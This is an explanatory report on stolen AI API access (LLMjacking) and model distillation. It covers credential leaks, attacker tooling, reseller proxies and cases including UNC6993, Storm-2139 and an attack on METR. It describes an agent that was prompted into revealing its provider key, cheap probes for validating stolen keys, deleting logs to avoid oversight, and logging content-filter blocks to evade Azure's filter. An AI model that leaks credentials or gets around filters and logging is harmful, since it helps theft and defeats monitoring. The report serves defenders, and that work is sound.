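# Stolen model access and model extraction as security incidents

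## API keys, model weights and the two kinds of theft

Most of the strongest AI language models run only on computers that their makers own or rent, and customers do not receive a copy. Customers' programs send text over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The provider charges for both the text it receives and the text it returns. The programs connect through an application programming interface (API), the set of calls by which one program uses another. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that the provider accepts as proof that the request comes from a particular customer. The key owner is the customer who holds the account behind the key and pays for its use.

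Outsiders abuse this arrangement in two main ways. LLMjacking is using a paid large language model (LLM) through someone else's stolen credentials or exposed system. Researchers at the security firm Sysdig coined the word in May 2024, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Model extraction is recovering a model's parameters or abilities by querying it, usually through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

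In November 2026, Google's threat analysts and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published a study of that year's LLMjacking cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the study, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and the total reached $1 million at some organisations before the attackers lost access. Press accounts of the study don't name the victims, so these figures depend on Google's own account, and Google sells models, cloud hosting and incident response.

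### One request and its bill

Suppose a company uses support software to summarise customers' letters. For each letter, the software sends the provider a request containing a prompt, made up of the letter and some instructions, and the name of a model. The API key goes in a header, a labelled line sent with the request but separate from the prompt. The provider checks the key, and the usage then counts towards an organisation and a project within it, according to OpenAI's *API Overview*, a reference page for developers.

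The provider's software splits the prompt into tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. The model reads and writes in tokens, and the provider bills by them. The model computes a likely next token from all the tokens before it, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The provider then sends the answer to the customer's program with some headers. At OpenAI, these include a unique request ID, the processing time, and the number of requests and tokens the customer has left before reaching its rate limit, a cap on use over a given period.

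The charge for a text request is, in its simplest form:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

The AWS manual page *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* shows a sample record of a request with 25 input tokens and 150 output tokens. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that request costs about 0.4 cents, too little to notice on an invoice. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes a case from a Google study in which an attacker with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second, and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in token costs. If the whole bill came from those calls, they cost just under $2 each on average, about five hundred times as much as the sample request.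 The attacker was therefore probably sending very long prompts, generating very long answers or using the most expensive models.

### Why possession of the key is enough

An API key of this kind is a bearer credential. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such credentials, defines a bearer credential as one that any possessor can use in the same ways as any other possessor. The holder does not have to prove possession of a further cryptographic key.

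Passwords and second factors do not help much against the theft of an API key, because they guard an earlier step. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the usual sequence, in which a person logs in, perhaps with a second factor, and then generates keys that let programs work without an interactive login. Programs that run unattended need such keys because they cannot answer a prompt on somebody's phone. A thief who copies a key therefore does not have to log in. According to Infor.pl, the provider treats the thief's calls as ordinary consumption and bills the customer. The provider may still notice an unfamiliar network address or a sudden rise in volume, but the key will pass authentication until it expires or somebody revokes it.

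OpenAI also accepts short-lived access tokens, which a program replaces by obtaining new ones. These are bearer credentials too, so a thief can use a stolen token as easily as an API key, but for less time.

A cloud credential can give access to more than a model key does. Many companies buy models through a cloud host, a business that rents out computing and storage and also offers models. The cloud credential identifies a user or program to the customer's whole cloud account, and the customer sets its permissions. Amazon's model service, Bedrock, uses both kinds of credential. According to AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock*, a long-term Bedrock key works only with Bedrock and starts with limited permissions, which an administrator can widen. The administrator can set the key to expire after a day or a year, or let it last indefinitely, which Amazon advises against. A short-term key lasts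 at most 12 hours and has the same permissions as the user or program that generated it, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*. AWS's *Control permissions for generating and using Amazon Bedrock API keys* explains that creating long-term keys requires its own permission in the account's identity system, and a stolen cloud credential may have that permission.

Attackers have used these wider powers. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on a group it calls UNC6993, which tried to generate more API keys and switch on services inside victims' cloud projects and ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another attacker signed victims' accounts up to pay-as-you-go agreements and picked premium models. The Japanese technology outlet ITmedia describes a third case in *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, where the intruder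 began with a GitHub access token that a developer had exposed by mistake. The intruder then entered the company's Google Cloud environment, turned on a Gemini service, and created a rogue program identity with editing rights, which would have remained in place even if the GitHub token had been cancelled. The intruder also exported that identity's keys and searched database tables for further credentials.

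Public identifiers and secret credentials are not always easy to tell apart in practice. Truffle Security, a firm that searches for leaked secrets, found that Google used one key format for both secret credentials and public identifiers, which it had told developers were safe to embed in web pages. Some of the old public keys also gave access to Gemini, Google's family of models, so anyone holding one could read uploaded files and cached data and run up charges. Google told The Hacker News (2026) that it had worked with the researchers and now detects and blocks attempts to reach Gemini with leaked keys. The outlet knew of no confirmed exploitation, though a Reddit user blamed a stolen key for $82,314.44 in charges over two days on an account that normally spent $180 a month. Key owners have to check what each key gives access to, because the name "API key" doesn't tell them.

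### Theft of access and theft of capability

In a theft of access, someone uses the model with a stolen API key, and the key's owner loses money and quota until the key stops working.

Theft of capability harms the provider because the attacker keeps the model's answers and trains another model on them. Revoking a key doesn't remove the answers the attacker has already saved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes distillation as a process by which a second model learns to replicate the knowledge and abilities of the first. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes adversarial when the first model's provider has not given permission. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a claim by Michael Kratsios,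 a White House technology official, that adversarial distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. His wording leaves open how much ability carries over.

Stolen access and model extraction can each happen without the other. Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4* describes how a chat user in 2023 collected OpenAI keys from source code that developers had published and shared them with a community of more than 800 people, who ran up charges on the owners' accounts. The article doesn't suggest that anyone trained a model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, but it mentions no stolen customer keys. Cases that combine both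 are harder to document. OpenCode, whose Console service stored customers' provider keys, called its October 2026 breach a large-scale distillation attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. However, UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users* reports experts' objection that nobody has proven the keys were used for distillation.

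| Case | Who pays | Do the answers train another model? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key used for chat | The key owner | No | Shared OpenAI keys in 2023 (Dark Reading) |
| Fraudulent account used for distillation | Whoever funds the account | Yes | Campaigns that Anthropic alleges |
| Stolen key used for distillation | The key owner | Yes | OpenCode's claim, unproven (UA.News) |

An invoice is therefore poor evidence of the second kind of theft. A sudden bill of $50,000 strongly suggests that a stranger used the key, but it doesn't show whether they used it to chat, resell access or collect training data for a laboratory. If a fraudulent account pays its own bills, no customer sees an unexpected charge.

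### Weights and outputs

Press reports often use "stolen model" for both stolen access and model extraction, though neither takes the model itself. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model indefinitely without the provider, who cannot cut them off by revoking a key.

An ordinary API key gives access to a model's outputs, but not to the file containing its weights. OpenAI's *API Reference* lists the outputs for a prompt as one or more completions and, if the caller asks for them, the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position. A distiller who collects millions of these outputs still has to supply a model to train and the computing power to train it. The resulting model has different weights and imitates the original to some degree.

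Taking the weights means breaking into a system that stores them. Techzine, reporting on an earlier Google study from September 2026, lists the theft of organisations' proprietary models and extraction campaigns against Google's own models as separate findings. Some of those campaigns exceeded 100 million prompts, but the attackers were still collecting answers rather than weights. Customers' weights may be the most exposed to a stolen credential, because a company that trains or adapts its own model often keeps the file in cloud storage, and a cloud credential with permission to read that storage could reach it. ITmedia reports Google's warning that state spies and data thieves pursue companies' own models and training data.

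### What a request leaves behind, and who can read it

Request telemetry is the set of records that the parties keep of each request. AWS publishes an unusually full list of the fields in a Bedrock record:

- the time of the call and the cloud region that served it
- the account, and the user or program within it that made the call
- a unique request ID
- the operation and the model
- any labels the caller chose to add, such as a team name
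- the prompt and the answer
- the number of tokens in each direction

The list doesn't include price, but an investigator can work it out from the model and the token counts. It also omits the caller's network address, which the investigator has to get from the cloud's separate audit log. Sumo Logic, a log-analysis company, publishes samples of both records, and each has a request ID that can be used to match them. A larger problem is that Amazon leaves Bedrock's own logging off by default, and it covers calls through only one of Bedrock's endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests. A company that turns it on after discovering a thief can't recover the thief's earlier prompts. It may still have totals from the dashboards described in AWS's *Model Invocations*, which count successful requests and tokens by model.

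The provider has the broadest view because it can compare accounts, which no single customer can do. Anthropic says it linked accounts to laboratories through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Its post gives totals and one approximated prompt but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

Key owners have a limited view of what a thief does with a stolen key. They can read usage and cost figures through OpenAI endpoints listed in API Evangelist, a catalogue of APIs. OpenAI also recommends that customers log request IDs, but it returns each ID to whoever sent the request, so the IDs of a thief's calls go to the thief.

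Some teams send their requests through a gateway, software that holds keys for several providers and passes the requests on to them. The gateway can record which team member made each request, which the provider may not be able to tell if the whole team shares one key. But if a thief copies a key from the gateway and calls the provider directly, the gateway has no record of those calls.

Attackers can split the record of their requests further by sending them through several routes. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarises a September 2026 advisory in which US agencies said the companies they accused had sent requests through providers' own APIs, cloud hosts, third-party aggregators and grey-market "transfer stations". A transfer station is a kind of reseller proxy, a server that forwards strangers' requests through accounts or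 keys it controls. The provider sees the proxy's address and account, and perhaps only the proxy's operator can tell which customer sent which prompt.

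## How attackers obtain working credentials

In the incidents Google studied, attackers most often got in through exposed or stolen cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). These included employees' cloud credentials, GitHub access tokens, active login sessions and the keys of service accounts, which are accounts used by programs rather than people. Some attackers found model keys directly in public code.

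The published figures do not show which route is the most common. Companies usually call in Mandiant after a serious breach, so its cases probably lean towards intrusions with large bills. Scans of public code find only the keys that developers left there. A key that malware copied from a laptop may not show up in either set of figures.

### Keys in public code

The quickest way to give a program its API key is to write the key into the source code, but a developer who then publishes the code also publishes the key. Dark Reading described a 2023 case in which this happened to OpenAI customers. Someone collected their keys from Replit, a website where people write, run and share programs, without having to break into anything. Each key gave access to whichever OpenAI models its owner could use, at the owner's expense. The owners could have prevented this by keeping their keys in a secret store,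 which is separate from the published code and which the program reads when it runs.

Developers now make the same mistake on a much larger scale. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked credentials, scans the commits (saved changes to code) that developers publish on the code-hosting site GitHub. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in commits from 2025, 81% more than in 2024. The number of new secrets of all kinds rose 34%, to 28.65 million.

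An unknown share of the AI secrets does not give access to a language model. GitGuardian's category also covers search, workflow and monitoring tools that developers use alongside models, and leaks of keys for these tools grew five times as fast as leaks of keys for the model companies' services. Better detection may also account for part of the rise, because GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many for AI services, and can now identify keys it would once have classed as generic.

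GitHub blocks some leaks with Push Protection, a filter that rejects commits containing keys in formats it recognises. The filter doesn't recognise a new provider's keys until some time after the provider appears. GitGuardian gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company for which it found 113,000 new keys in 2025.

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public GitHub code in 2025 in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when GitGuardian found them. Many gave access to databases or search services rather than models. Popular setup guides had encouraged developers to put keys in configuration files by showing examples that did so.

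GitGuardian also retested old leaks and found that more than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The share was 66% for secrets confirmed in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. These rates cover secrets of every kind and exclude those that had already stopped working when GitGuardian first checked, so multiplying the 1.28 million AI secrets by 64% would not give the number of live AI keys. The rates do suggest that a key that works when it leaks will often keep working for years. GitGuardian says this happens because teams copy the same key into build systems, container images and several code repositories, then hesitate to replace it for fear of breaking a live service.

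The owner of a key exposed in published code has to revoke it, because deleting it from the code leaves it in the repository's history, and other people may already have copies. Scanning code before publication takes less work, and it matters more as developers publish more code written with AI. In 2025, 3.2% of public commits made with Anthropic's Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits, though the gap had closed by December. For much of the year, the assisted commits were also about twice as long, so each one had more opportunities for a mistake.

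A key that is harmless when published can become dangerous later. The Hacker News reported that Truffle Security found nearly 3,000 Google keys in the code of public websites, where developers had put them for services such as embedded maps. The keys gave access to Gemini only once someone enabled the Gemini API on the same cloud project, so a company could expose a working model key without changing its website. According to the United Nations University, Google promised narrower default permissions for new keys but had not finished the underlying fix by 19 February 2026. Owners who had restricted their website keys to the maps service would have avoided the problem.

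### Flaws in web applications

A web application that calls a model keeps its key on the server, where visitors cannot see it. The key is often stored in an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. If a flaw lets an outsider run commands on the server, the outsider can read the key and any cloud credentials stored with it. Sysdig reported that intruders took cloud credentials this way in 2024 through a flaw in the web framework Laravel.

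Server owners may have only days to install a fix. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* cites React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web framework that attackers exploited days after its disclosure.

Attackers have also automated the search for credentials. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a suspected criminal who used an AI coding chatbot and AI agents to plan, build and run a mass credential-harvesting campaign in less than six hours. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, collected credentials and changed network addresses without human help. They ran inside the cloud account of an organisation the attacker had already breached, so their requests came from legitimate addresses. Google says the campaign compromised thousands of third-party credentials. On another attacker's exposed server, Google's analysts found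 a dashboard for checking and organising more than 23,800 stolen secrets. That total includes both cloud keys and AI keys, so it can't be used to count cases of stolen model access.

Attackers can also obtain a key from an exposed application without a conventional break-in. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had an agent dashboard that outsiders could reach. An attacker found it, prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits used would have been worth about $600,000. A login requirement on the dashboard would have kept the attacker out. Even without a login, the agent would have had no key to reveal if a separate program had added the key to outgoing requests.

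Moving a key from an environment variable to a cloud secret manager gives limited protection, because the application still needs permission to fetch the key and an intruder who controls the application has the same permission. The Hacker News lists the theft of API keys from cloud secret managers among the techniques in Google's cases. Patching software promptly remains the main defence. Allowing the server to connect only to the addresses it needs also makes it harder for an intruder to send the key out.

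### Malware on developers' computers

Coding assistants and similar tools run on developers' own computers and need a credential each time they start. Many store it as plain text in a local configuration file. Infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and browser sessions, now look for these files too. ITmedia's account of Google's September 2026 report names two such programs, LUMMAC.V2 and ACRSTEALER. The targeted files often contain paid API keys and settings that route requests to custom models. SecurityBrief US, covering the same report, identifies them as coding assistants' configuration files.

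The malware can arrive during routine maintenance. JetStream Security's *LLM Keys Are Being Targeted. Are You Protected?* (2026) describes an employee who wanted to update the command-line tools for Claude and asked Google AI for instructions. The attack ended with a program that copied LLM API keys. On 7 May 2026, only 3 of 93 antivirus vendors flagged the program as suspicious. This is one case, reported by a security vendor with an interest in the problem, but it suggests that companies shouldn't rely on antivirus software to protect a key stored in a text file.

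In an attack known as Shai-Hulud 2, attackers planted malware in packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The malware searched for secrets on every machine that installed an infected package. GitGuardian analysed the results from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets of all kinds. At least 3,760 still worked, including more than 1,000 GitHub access tokens. Of the machines, 59% were build servers, which test and package code automatically, rather than personal computers. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine on average, so removing it from one file would have left several copies behind.

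Some coding tools use a login instead of an API key. The developer signs in through a browser, and the tool receives a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens so that the developer doesn't have to log in again every few hours. A thief who copies the refresh token can make the same exchange from another computer, so the short life of each access token no longer limits the theft. Changing the password may not help unless the provider also cancels the refresh token. Providers can reduce the risk by issuing a new refresh token at each exchange and refusing the old one. Any later attempt to use the old token then suggests that somebody has a copy. ITmedia's account mentions API keys and routing settings but not refresh tokens, so it doesn't show how often infostealers take them.

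Developers can keep credentials in the operating system's protected store, which defeats malware that only copies files. The store is less effective against malware that runs under the developer's account, because that malware may be able to request the credential just as the coding tool does.

### Service-account keys and GitHub access tokens

Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 83% of the compromises it covers from the second half of 2025 to identity compromise, meaning attackers misused somebody's credentials. The figure covers cloud intrusions in general, but the same credentials also give access to the cloud host's model services.

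A service-account key lets a program act in a cloud account with no person present. It typically works from any computer and may have no expiry date. The damage a thief can do with a stolen key depends on the permissions the administrator has given the service account. In one of Google's cases, the key had broad permissions over a whole cloud project. A program that only sends prompts to a model doesn't need such permissions. Without them, the thief could have used the model but not the rest of the project.

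A GitHub personal access token lets a program read or change code on behalf of the developer who created it. The token doesn't give access to a model by itself, but the intruder in ITmedia's case started with one and later ran AI services in the victim's Google Cloud environment. Credentials stored in private code are a likely link. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones, and it thinks developers are less careful with code they expect to stay private. Attackers in Google's cases copied private code and searched it for credentials, according to The Hacker News. One of them used a stolen GitHub access token to read private repositories, then exploited a suspected flaw in a web application running in the victim's cloud.

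Attackers can also use a login that requires a second factor to create an access key that doesn't. In one case, they compromised employees' cloud credentials and used a program to generate new access keys. In another, they exploited service accounts that could issue temporary credentials for more powerful accounts, which gave them access to the secrets of the whole environment. Administrators can prevent much of this by allowing only the accounts that need to create credentials to do so. They can also let programs obtain short-lived credentials from the cloud host, so that there is no permanent key file to steal.

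### UNC6993 and the pasted access token

UNC6993, one of the groups in Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), used both a cloud key and phishing. The prefix UNC marks activity that Google's analysts have not yet tied to a known group. UNC6993 breached a victim's cloud through a misconfigured service-account key and used that access to reach a model API. It is unclear from the press accounts where the group found the key or how it was misconfigured. The group then tried to generate extra API keys, which could have kept working if the victim had cancelled only the service-account key.

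UNC6993 also ran a fake portal that invited people to join a group of LLM users. The portal sent visitors to a model service's real website and asked them to copy a block of data from there and paste it into the portal. The data contained an active access token, which let UNC6993 use the visitor's account without the password or two-factor authentication.

A stolen access token, like a stolen API key, works without the password or second factor because the service checks those only at login. The browser sends the token with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page, and the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. UNC6993 stole its victims' tokens after they had logged in correctly on a genuine website.

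Other phishers capture a session by relaying the login. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* describes a group called TA419, which showed AI policy specialists a false Microsoft login page and forwarded what they typed to Microsoft in real time. Microsoft accepted the password and one-time code, and TA419 kept the session cookies, which work much like an access token. TA419 was not after model access. Proofpoint, the security firm that tracks the group, recommends passkeys, which work only with the website that registered them and so cannot complete a login through a false page. A passkey would not have stopped UNC6993's portal, though, because the victims logged in at the real site and pasted the access token later.

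A model service can limit this kind of theft by tying each access token to the device that received it, or by requiring a new login when a token appears on an unfamiliar network. Users can protect themselves by never pasting session data from one website into another. It is unclear how many people fell for the portal. TechRadar reports charges of over $100,000 after the group acquired API keys, but does not connect those charges to the portal.

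### Gateways and other shared key stores

A gateway stores a company's provider keys and issues its own keys, often called virtual keys, to the teams that use it. Developers never see the provider's key, so a leak from one laptop exposes only a virtual key, which can have its own spending limit. But the gateway needs access to every provider key, its records of the virtual keys, and usually a database password, so an intruder who takes it over can get all of them at once.

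LiteLLM, a commonly used gateway, was the target in at least two incidents. In one of Google's cases, an attacker exploited a flaw, CVE-2026-40217, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials, according to Help Net Security. A gateway's administrator can generally create keys and change limits, so a flaw of this kind could let someone with one team's key control the gateway for every team, which removes the separation that makes virtual keys safer than shared ones. Help Net Security doesn't explain how the flaw works or what the attacker took from the gateway.

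Microsoft (2026) investigated another LiteLLM compromise and published much more of the evidence. Its analysts believe the intruder probably combined two flaws. CVE-2026-42271 lets a logged-in user run commands on the server through a feature for testing tool connections. CVE-2026-48710 can let a request bypass the login check. Together, they can let an outsider without credentials take control of an internet-facing gateway.

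The intruder first read the gateway's environment variables and picked out provider keys, the gateway's master key, passwords and the connection details for its database. A later program used those details to copy the tables of models and virtual keys, which could contain more provider keys. The intruder also prepared the server to mine cryptocurrency and installed a way to return. Microsoft's records show the theft of credentials and the misuse of the server's own computing power, but its account doesn't describe anyone using the stolen keys to run models. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers steal credentials from gateways, but weaker evidence of LLMjacking.

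Microsoft found another method on a server running RAGFlow, software that lets a model search a company's documents. The intruder altered the application to copy each provider key as someone entered it in the settings. The altered code could load again whenever the service restarted. A company that entered new keys without first rebuilding the server would have given those to the intruder too.

Hosted developer tools store many companies' keys in one place. GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery.ai, a registry that hosts MCP servers, the programs that connect models to tools. The flaw exposed a credential that let its holder run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. GitGuardian reported this as a vulnerability, not a theft. OpenCode's Console, which was breached in October 2026, also stored its customers' provider keys. Customers cannot patch a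 hosted service themselves, so they depend on limiting what each stored key can do.

Microsoft advises companies to protect a gateway as they would their most sensitive secret stores, by patching it quickly, requiring a login on every interface and keeping its management pages off the public internet. Keeping those pages private would probably have blocked the LiteLLM intrusion, since Microsoft believes the attacker came in through an exposed part of the gateway. Microsoft also recommends moving provider keys out of environment variables and into a managed secret store. That would have hindered the first stage of the theft, but the gateway must still fetch the keys to work, so an intruder who controls it may be able to fetch them too. A thief with the provider's key can then bypass spending limits on virtual keys by calling the provider directly, which leaves only the limits that the provider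 enforces.

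## How stolen access is tested, pooled and resold

A thief who copies a key first has to find out which models it works with and how much use it allows. The thief can then use the models personally or sell access. The intruders in the first documented case of LLMjacking, in 2024, seem to have planned to sell it.

### The first documented case

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who stole cloud credentials through a flaw in Laravel, entered the victim's cloud account and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models there. The flaw has a catalogue number from 2021, so the system's owner probably had about three years to install a fix.

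Brucato's team at Sysdig also found the program the intruders used to check credentials. It could test keys for ten services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the model services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Such a program suits someone who has collected many different credentials and wants to know which are worth keeping, rather than someone who only wants to chat with Claude.

To test stolen credentials on Amazon's Bedrock, the intruders sent a request that named a model but set an invalid limit on the length of the answer. Bedrock returned an access-denied error if the credential had no permission to use the model, and an error about the limit if it did. The intruders could therefore check access without having the model generate any text. The failed request still appears in the cloud's audit log, and Sysdig published a detection rule that looks for the error about the limit.

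The intruders also looked up the account's logging settings, which told them in advance whether anyone would be able to read their requests.

The evidence that they meant to sell access is circumstantial. Their checking program referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program that forwards many people's requests to models without showing them the keys. Some requests made with the stolen credentials also carried a software label matching that program. The proxy's developers state that it will not use an Amazon key with logging turned on, for the sake of "privacy". However, Brucato does not document a sale, and he mentions collecting data to train another model as a second possible motive.

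Brucato also estimated how much such an attack could cost the victim in a day. Claude 2 then cost $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens, an average of $0.016. Amazon's initial quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each cloud region, and he assumed that the attacker would use four regions:

daily cost = (500,000 ÷ 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

This is a worst case at 2024 prices, not a bill a victim received. It assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens and an attacker who uses the whole quota every minute of the day. Such an attacker would also leave no quota for the victim's own programs, which would stop working.

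Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day, because by then attackers could use Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. The figure was still a calculation, but Google has since reported real charges of that size.

### Quiet tests and changed settings

Thieves were still testing keys quietly in 2026. One group in Google's cases collected keys from public GitHub code and checked them with very small requests. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* explains that these requests limited the model's answer to a single token. That was enough to confirm that a key worked, but it cost too little to set off the victims' alerts for unusual consumption.

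Attackers also use harmless questions to learn which model they have reached. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, recorded strangers asking how many states there are in the US. The strangers were looking for misconfigured proxies and gateways that gave outsiders access to paid models. The wording of an answer can help identify the model, and the question would not look suspicious to anyone reviewing the prompts.

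In the 2024 Laravel case, the intruders tried models that the victim had already enabled. By September of that year, Sysdig had seen intruders enable more models themselves. Some also deleted the logging settings, whereas earlier attackers had avoided accounts that kept logs. Deleting the settings stops Bedrock from saving later prompts and answers, but the cloud's audit log still records the deletion, each later call and the model used. A key owner who sees that someone has turned off logging has good reason to investigate, even if the bill looks normal.

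Attackers also adopted a new Bedrock interface within 30 days of its launch. Calls through it appear in the audit log under a different name, so detection rules written for the older calls would miss them. Key owners have to update their rules when a cloud host adds a new way to call a model.

A company can become a victim without using AI. In several of the 2026 incidents that Mandiant investigated, the victim's AI services were off when the attackers broke in and turned them on with stolen access keys, according to Help Net Security. Cloud hosts may require customers to request access to a model before using it, but Brucato calls this step a speed bump and warns against treating it as a security measure. Administrators can better protect a company by denying most accounts permission to enable models.

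### How a reseller proxy works

A reseller proxy works much like a company's gateway, but its operator either has no right to the keys or has no right to share them. The operator loads the keys into a pool and tracks which models each key can access. Each buyer gets the proxy's address and a password or key that works only there.

The buyer's program then sends its requests to the proxy instead of the provider. For each request, the proxy checks that the buyer has paid, chooses a key that works with the requested model, and forwards the request with that key attached. The provider returns the answer to the proxy, which passes it to the buyer. The operator collects the buyer's subscription fee, while the provider bills the key owner for the usage.

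Buyers never receive the stolen key. With it, they could call the provider directly and stop paying the operator. They could also share it, and the extra use would make the key's owner more likely to notice the theft.

The operator also needs to meter use, because one very active buyer could exhaust a key's quota for everyone else. Infor.pl lists metering among the functions of the resale services in Google's study. Brucato found a public proxy that displayed its token counts and costs, though he had no evidence linking it to the Laravel case.

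Keys in the pool stop working when their owners revoke them, so the operator needs a steady supply of new ones. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, some sellers offer "guaranteed access", meaning they replace an account for free if the provider blocks it. A buyer with this guarantee may notice only a short interruption when a victim discovers the theft.

Some attackers create their own replacement accounts inside the victim's cloud. TechRadar quotes Google on a "burn and rotate" strategy, in which an attacker continually created and deleted short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits. The attacker also checked the cloud host's billing pages to see how much the activity was costing. Revoking one of these accounts would have achieved little while the attacker could still create more, so the victim had to find and disable the identity that was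 creating them.

The security company CrowdStrike investigated a case that shows how a proxy's traffic can look to a key owner. In May 2026, an attacker accessed a cloud identity with a long-term key, according to Business Standard's *LLMJacking*. When the cloud service refused access to its models, the attacker obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions and completed the access requirements in the administrative console. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, about 1,600 a second, before the service began to limit them.

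Many of these requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers. They varied in length and went to several models in several regions, while small "health checks" tested whether the service was still available. An ordinary application usually sends more uniform requests because it repeats the same few jobs. But a large company's own gateway can also produce very mixed traffic, so an investigator has to compare the requests with the account's past use.

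Each party sees a different part of this traffic:

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Its own prompts and answers, and the proxy's address | Whose key pays, and whether the model is the one advertised |
| Proxy operator | All buyers' prompts and answers, the keys and the amount of use | How close a key owner is to discovering the theft |
| Provider | The key owner's account, the requests and the address they came from | Which buyer sent each request |
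| Key owner | Calls, models, token totals and cost, plus prompts if its own logging is on | The buyers, and the other keys in the pool |

The operator can therefore read and save everything buyers send. Buyers who paste in private documents or source code give them to a stranger who may already be handling stolen credentials. An operator could also save the model's answers and sell them as training data for another model.

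### Who used the stolen access in 2024

Sysdig read prompts from some early users of stolen access by monitoring attackers' Bedrock calls for several months with logging turned on. Some attackers did not check for logging. About 95% of the content was role-play, in which a person chats with the model as if it were a fictional character. Most of these conversations were sexual. English was the main language in 80% of the prompts that Sysdig analysed further, and Korean came second with 10%.

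Role-play is expensive because the conversations are long and interactive. Many role-players use SillyTavern, a program that provides the chat window but no model, so they have to find their own access. Sysdig describes a market that developed to supply that access, where OAI Reverse Proxy is the most popular software for sharing keys. The keys in the shared pools came from paid accounts and free trials as well as theft. A buyer may therefore not know that a request is running on a stolen key, and finding a proxy doesn't by itself prove that its operator stole anything.

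Sanctions created another group of users. Amazon restricted its services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and one set of prompts came from someone at a Russian university who used stolen Amazon credentials to work on a degree project about a chatbot. Sysdig believes the person reached Claude through a bot hosted outside Russia.

The 95% figure describes only the attackers who failed to check for logging. People with more to hide, such as those writing malware, had a stronger reason to check, so Sysdig's sample probably contains too few of them. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, told IT Brew in *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that she had seen attackers move from college homework to building an attack tool within about 24 months. The attackers in her later example ran their tool on a model that its owner had left open to the internet without a login, rather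 than using a stolen key.

### Storm-2139 and Microsoft's lawsuit

Microsoft has published the most detailed description of a reseller proxy and the people involved. In late July 2024, it discovered someone using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud, to produce prohibited content. In December, it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 27 February, named four defendants. The details below are Microsoft's allegations.

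The scheme used two programs. The first, de3u, ran on the user's computer and provided a simple form for requesting pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Users did not need to write code or have a key. De3u sent each request to the second program, a version of OAI Reverse Proxy, which forwarded it to Azure with a stolen key. When Azure returned a picture, the proxy saved a copy on a rented Amazon server, recorded the prompt and passed the picture to the user.

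The proxy also recorded when Microsoft's content filter blocked a request. Microsoft alleges this information helped the group work out how to get around the filter. The software could also remove the hidden label that marked a picture as made by Azure's image generator. The defendants allegedly made thousands of harmful images.

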